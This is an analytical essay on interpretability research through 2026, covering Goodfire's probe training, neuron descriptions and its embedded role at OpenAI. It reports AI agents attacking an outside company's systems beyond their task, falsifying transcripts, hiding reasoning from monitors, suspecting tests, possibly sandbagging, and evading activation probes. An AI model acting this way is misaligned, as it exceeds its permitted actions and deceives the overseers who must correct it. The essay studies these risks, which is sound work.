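The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from fixing or withdrawing false claims after a probe flagged them, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when the team gave it the same monitoring and inserted its corrections. Goodfire's announcement that it had cut hallucinations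 by half is accurate for the whole system, but much of the reduction depended on the monitoring.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on average, compared with 63.6 before, so its improvement didn't come from saying less. It also did about as well on standard benchmarks. But the probes caught only 56% of the hallucinations, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those, or about a third of the total. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes, although the team checked samples by hand.

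For Ho, this is evidence that information inside a model can improve training cheaply. It is weaker evidence for reverse-engineering models, because the probes learned from labelled examples, and nobody had to work out how Gemma represents facts. Nanda, who told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", could accept the result without changing his mind about full understanding.

### Tracing bad behaviour to the training data

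The work Goodfire published in June 2026 on models from Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, is closer to the debugging Ho had described. Ai2 publishes the training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the finished networks. A late stage of Olmo 3's training used pairs of responses, with one marked as better. This stage made the model more capable but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when they were presented as part of a story.

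Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers could then change those examples and measure whether Olmo became safer without losing its other gains. Their method can also predict, before a full training run, what a dataset will teach a model. It revealed an effect that nobody would have tested for, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

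Though silly, the fish stories are an example of the unexpected changes that Ho hoped interpretability would reveal. The researchers could find this one because Ai2 had published everything. Only the developer could do the same for a model whose training data is secret.

### Training on the test

In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, Amodei compared the proposed "brain scan" to a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training so they can check a model fairly. Developers would have to keep the scan out of training so that models didn't learn to fool it. He added that even running the scan repeatedly and adjusting training in response would gradually make it less reliable as a test.

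Goodfire's plan seems to break this rule. The post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* called it an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", safety researchers' nickname for training against the methods used to check a model, and asked whether the company was managing the risk properly. One reply defended the general idea, with qualifications, but took no position on Goodfire.

McGrath agrees that the danger is real and that naive versions of the technique fail. His main evidence is the hallucination experiment, in which the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processed the trained model's text. The trained model couldn't earn a reward by rearranging its activations, because the probes didn't read them during training. McGrath reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect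 hallucinations in the trained model.

That second finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Prasad and colleagues explain that they never trained the model for or against the probes that detect hallucinations, so it had no direct incentive to evade them. The probes that scored the corrections are a better test. They still picked out good corrections about as well when run on the trained model as on the frozen copy, though the team checked this in only one training run. The researchers acknowledge that more training might change the result.

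The frozen copy also limits what the method can do. It can estimate whether a claim is true because it learned many of the same facts as the trained model. But it receives only the trained model's text, which doesn't directly reveal that model's intentions, so it might not detect a plausible answer meant to mislead. The safeguard depends on not examining the trained model's internals during training, but Amodei hoped those internals would reveal deception. A 12-billion-parameter model that gets facts wrong is also a poor stand-in for a highly capable model that deceives deliberately.

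McGrath also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Faster methods, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, while slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, could test it before release. This might preserve an independent check, but McGrath points out that many of the tools share assumptions, such as superposition, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others. He calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he and Dan Balsam acknowledged that the techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. They argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to rule out any path to understanding and control.

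The Olmo method carries less of this risk, because the researchers change the data instead of rewarding the model for satisfying a probe. Amodei's warning about repeated testing would still apply if a developer used the same tools to choose the data and to approve the finished model.

### Silico

In April 2026, Goodfire released Silico, a product that lets engineers look inside a model and adjust it during training, according to AInauten's *Goodfire launches Silico, a mechanistic interpretability tool for debugging LLMs*. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* promises customers "the precision of written software". That promise is much bolder than what Balsam and McGrath said on the podcast, and neither the hallucination experiment nor the Olmo work shows that kind of precision.

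In the spring of 2026, Ho told MIT Technology Review, which covered the launch, that there was a "widening gap" between how well people understood AI models and how widely they were deploying them. Nine months earlier, he had written that researchers could win the race. He could still be right if understanding speeds up.

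## Summer to December 2026: whether understanding has kept pace

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to VandeHei and Allen's Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Brockman was promoting a product, and one such model isn't necessarily Amodei's "country of geniuses", but 2026 no longer looks far-fetched as the earliest date for powerful AI. In July, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark had attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

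Two days before Astra's release, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". An alignment audit checks whether a model has harmful tendencies or hidden aims. Hubinger thought auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up.

### Black-box testing becomes less reliable

The July attack offers mixed evidence for Hubinger's point. Investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, says they worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and that the words "activation" and "interpretability" never appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Agents had also looked into ways to falsify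 their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

The agents' own writing was still incriminating. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have caught the early activity more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time. If so, a black-box method would have been enough to detect that activity.

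That method may not work for much longer. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch a plan that never appears there, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

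Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests just before release could not have caught the July attack, because it happened much earlier in development. Models can also suspect that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 100 scenarios Anthropic used to tempt it into misbehaving, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test, according to Henry.

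A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well only for the test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Some misbehaviour returned when Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's sense of being tested. But the model still behaved no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thought recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

A capable model could also, in principle, do poor work on purpose without saying so. A poor answer to a hard task looks like an honest failure, so no single output would show that it was deliberate. Testers might find a pattern by comparing many outputs, for example on tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, but they couldn't determine its cause from the pattern.

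### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026, Ho's colleague Nick Cammarata argued that neural networks are much easier to read than most researchers believe. If superposition is right, researchers have to untangle a network's overlapping concepts before they can study anything. Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it.

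Much of this evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Its most famous puzzling neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a pairing that seemed arbitrary. Cammarata re-examined the model and concluded that the neuron was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in 2019 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

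InceptionV1's last layer was its messiest, and researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons there. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and says weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse. When Cammarata trained a version with newer design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

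Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a fairer test of superposition because the hypothesis predicts that smaller networks should pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, the small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. These are strong results for image models, but they rest on his own judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

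Language models are more relevant to Ho's argument. Cammarata attributes most of their remaining oddities to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new triggers during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

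A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, treat these as separate "neuron poles." Cammarata estimates from the audits that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, researchers on the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how fast understanding has grown.

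The 90% figure also depends on how many weak responses the auditors count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and an auditor could count that as one job or two. Cammarata says results were similar in models with trillions of parameters, but Henry quotes him admitting that the trillion-parameter example is "a hand-picked slice" and that full audits at this scale haven't begun.

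If Cammarata is right, Ho's case is stronger. Ho had argued that interpretability could scale because sparse autoencoders could, but DeepMind then found that the autoencoders lost information a safety team would need. Researchers who study neurons directly avoid this problem because they work on the original network rather than an approximation of it.

### What the neuron paper measured

Goodfire published technical results on November 10. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each word. The paper's authors include Cammarata and Tom McGrath, Ho's co-founder, but not Ho.

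The researchers first tested how much of the neurons' activity matters. Each time the model ran, they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word, rose by 2.9%. So on any given text, researchers can ignore most of the activity and still explain most of the model's predictions. This doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because a neuron that is barely active on one text may be essential on another. Loss is also an average over all words, many of them easy to predict, so a small rise could hide a larger rise on a few difficult ones.

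The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output. It grouped each neuron's firings by the job the neuron was doing, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects greatly outweighed the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Such a rare mode barely affects an average, but it could matter a great deal to an auditor looking for behaviour that a model shows only once in a million conversations.

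Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them in plain English, the kind of automated interpretability Ho had counted on. A separate model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time. But the comparison was with random text, and most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, so a vague description could score well, as an overly broad description of "stop" did in earlier research.

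In a harder test, the researchers tried to imitate the neuron. They switched it off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron does when it fires strongly, but miss about a quarter. They are less informative about weak activations, which the test left out.

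The agents could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what drives the neurons, because a description that only summarised the sample would be little help in writing text that produced a stronger response.

### Readable neurons in a poorly understood model

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. But Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, wrote that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

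Potts and Hilton responded to the essay before the paper came out. The paper weakens Potts's complaint about a hunch, because Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions against the model's behaviour, but it does much less to address Hilton's point.

Hilton and Cammarata can both be right, because Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe, while Hilton judges how much of the model's working anyone can explain. An engineer can know what every transistor in a computer chip does without knowing what program the chip is running. Neurons are more informative than transistors, since someone who knows that a neuron fires for Colorado at least knows something about the subject. But a model reaches an answer through many neurons acting together, and a network with a million neurons has about half a trillion pairs.

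Small errors can also compound, so good descriptions of individual neurons could still give a poor explanation of the whole computation. As a crude illustration, suppose each description captures 73% of what its neuron does and the losses multiply as a computation passes from one neuron to the next. The descriptions would account for about 4% of the computation after ten neurons and less than 0.01% after thirty. Real errors may partly cancel out, and Hilton's figure doesn't come from this calculation.

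The neurons are also only part of the network, and a complete list of neuron descriptions would leave out attention heads, which aren't neurons in the paper's sense. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This brings him closer to his critics than the essay's title suggests. He and Hilton still disagree about the outlook, because Cammarata thinks readable neurons will let researchers study circuits quickly and at scale, with AI agents running the experiments.

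Another objection concerns the texts on which Goodfire tested its methods. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but argues that a good theory has to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where the dangerous surprises are. The post suggests trying the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish, strings known to make models behave strangely, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should tell researchers more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt.

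This worry has a precedent. Henry recounts that in 2021 researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to stand for one simple concept, but the pattern didn't hold on a different dataset. Goodfire's agents did go beyond their 10 billion tokens by writing texts to activate particular neurons. But they wrote those texts to fit the neurons' descriptions, and a jailbreak might make a neuron do something its description leaves out. The objection is sound, and Goodfire or anyone else with enough computing power can test it, because Alibaba has released the model's parameters.

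Even a perfect description of when a neuron fires could leave researchers unsure whether a model is planning to deceive someone. A neuron for deception might fire then, but also when the model is summarising a spy novel. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Outsiders can't run such tests on the leading American models because the developers keep the parameters private. Goodfire gained a way around this restriction on November 16, when OpenAI announced that Goodfire would work inside the company alongside the research organisations Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the aim as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

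Goodfire's role is closer to engineering support than to an audit. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own platform to analyse the insides of models. Its main tasks are to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo, by contrast, will test four claims, including that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, and will publish two reports on them.

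Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", but he is still glad of it. That seems fair. Ho's company badly needed the chance to try its methods on some of the most capable models in the world, and this arrangement provides it. The public benefits less, because nobody has asked Goodfire to judge whether those models are safe.

Independent evaluators also have narrower access than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for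 such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI had also explored buying Goodfire. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information reported in a newsletter that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

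The offer shows how much a leading developer wanted these tools after its own models had surprised it, but it isn't evidence that the tools work. By staying independent, Goodfire kept the third-party role that Ho had described to Sequoia Capital. That role is now complicated because Anthropic owns part of the company and Anthropic's biggest rival has let Goodfire study unreleased models.

### Anthropic's new priorities

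Anthropic has moved away from pursuing the full understanding that Ho hopes for. On December 3, Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team's main aim had long been to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

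Lindsey's reasons are practical, and he doesn't say that full understanding is impossible. Claude and other models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to monitor activations directly for misaligned reasoning that models don't write down, and to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations. It still does basic research on how models think, but at several levels of abstraction rather than only by listing parts.

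This is the kind of work Amodei called for in April 2025, when Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic has not reached that goal yet. 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's update, reports that Anthropic considers its activation monitoring methods too unreliable to be the main defence, though they already catch some problems that black-box monitoring misses. The summary also reports that AI research agents have made early progress in locating the parts of a model involved in misalignment, which gives some support to Ho's view that AI will speed up the work.

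The monitors will be hard to make reliable if models learn to evade them. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe on a model's activations ended up missing every case it was meant to catch, though only when the attackers had access to the probe or control over training.

Lindsey's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so some of this work may produce results only after Anthropic's deadline. Anthropic may also struggle to tell whether it has met its goal of detecting most of a model's problems, because it would need to estimate how many its tools miss.
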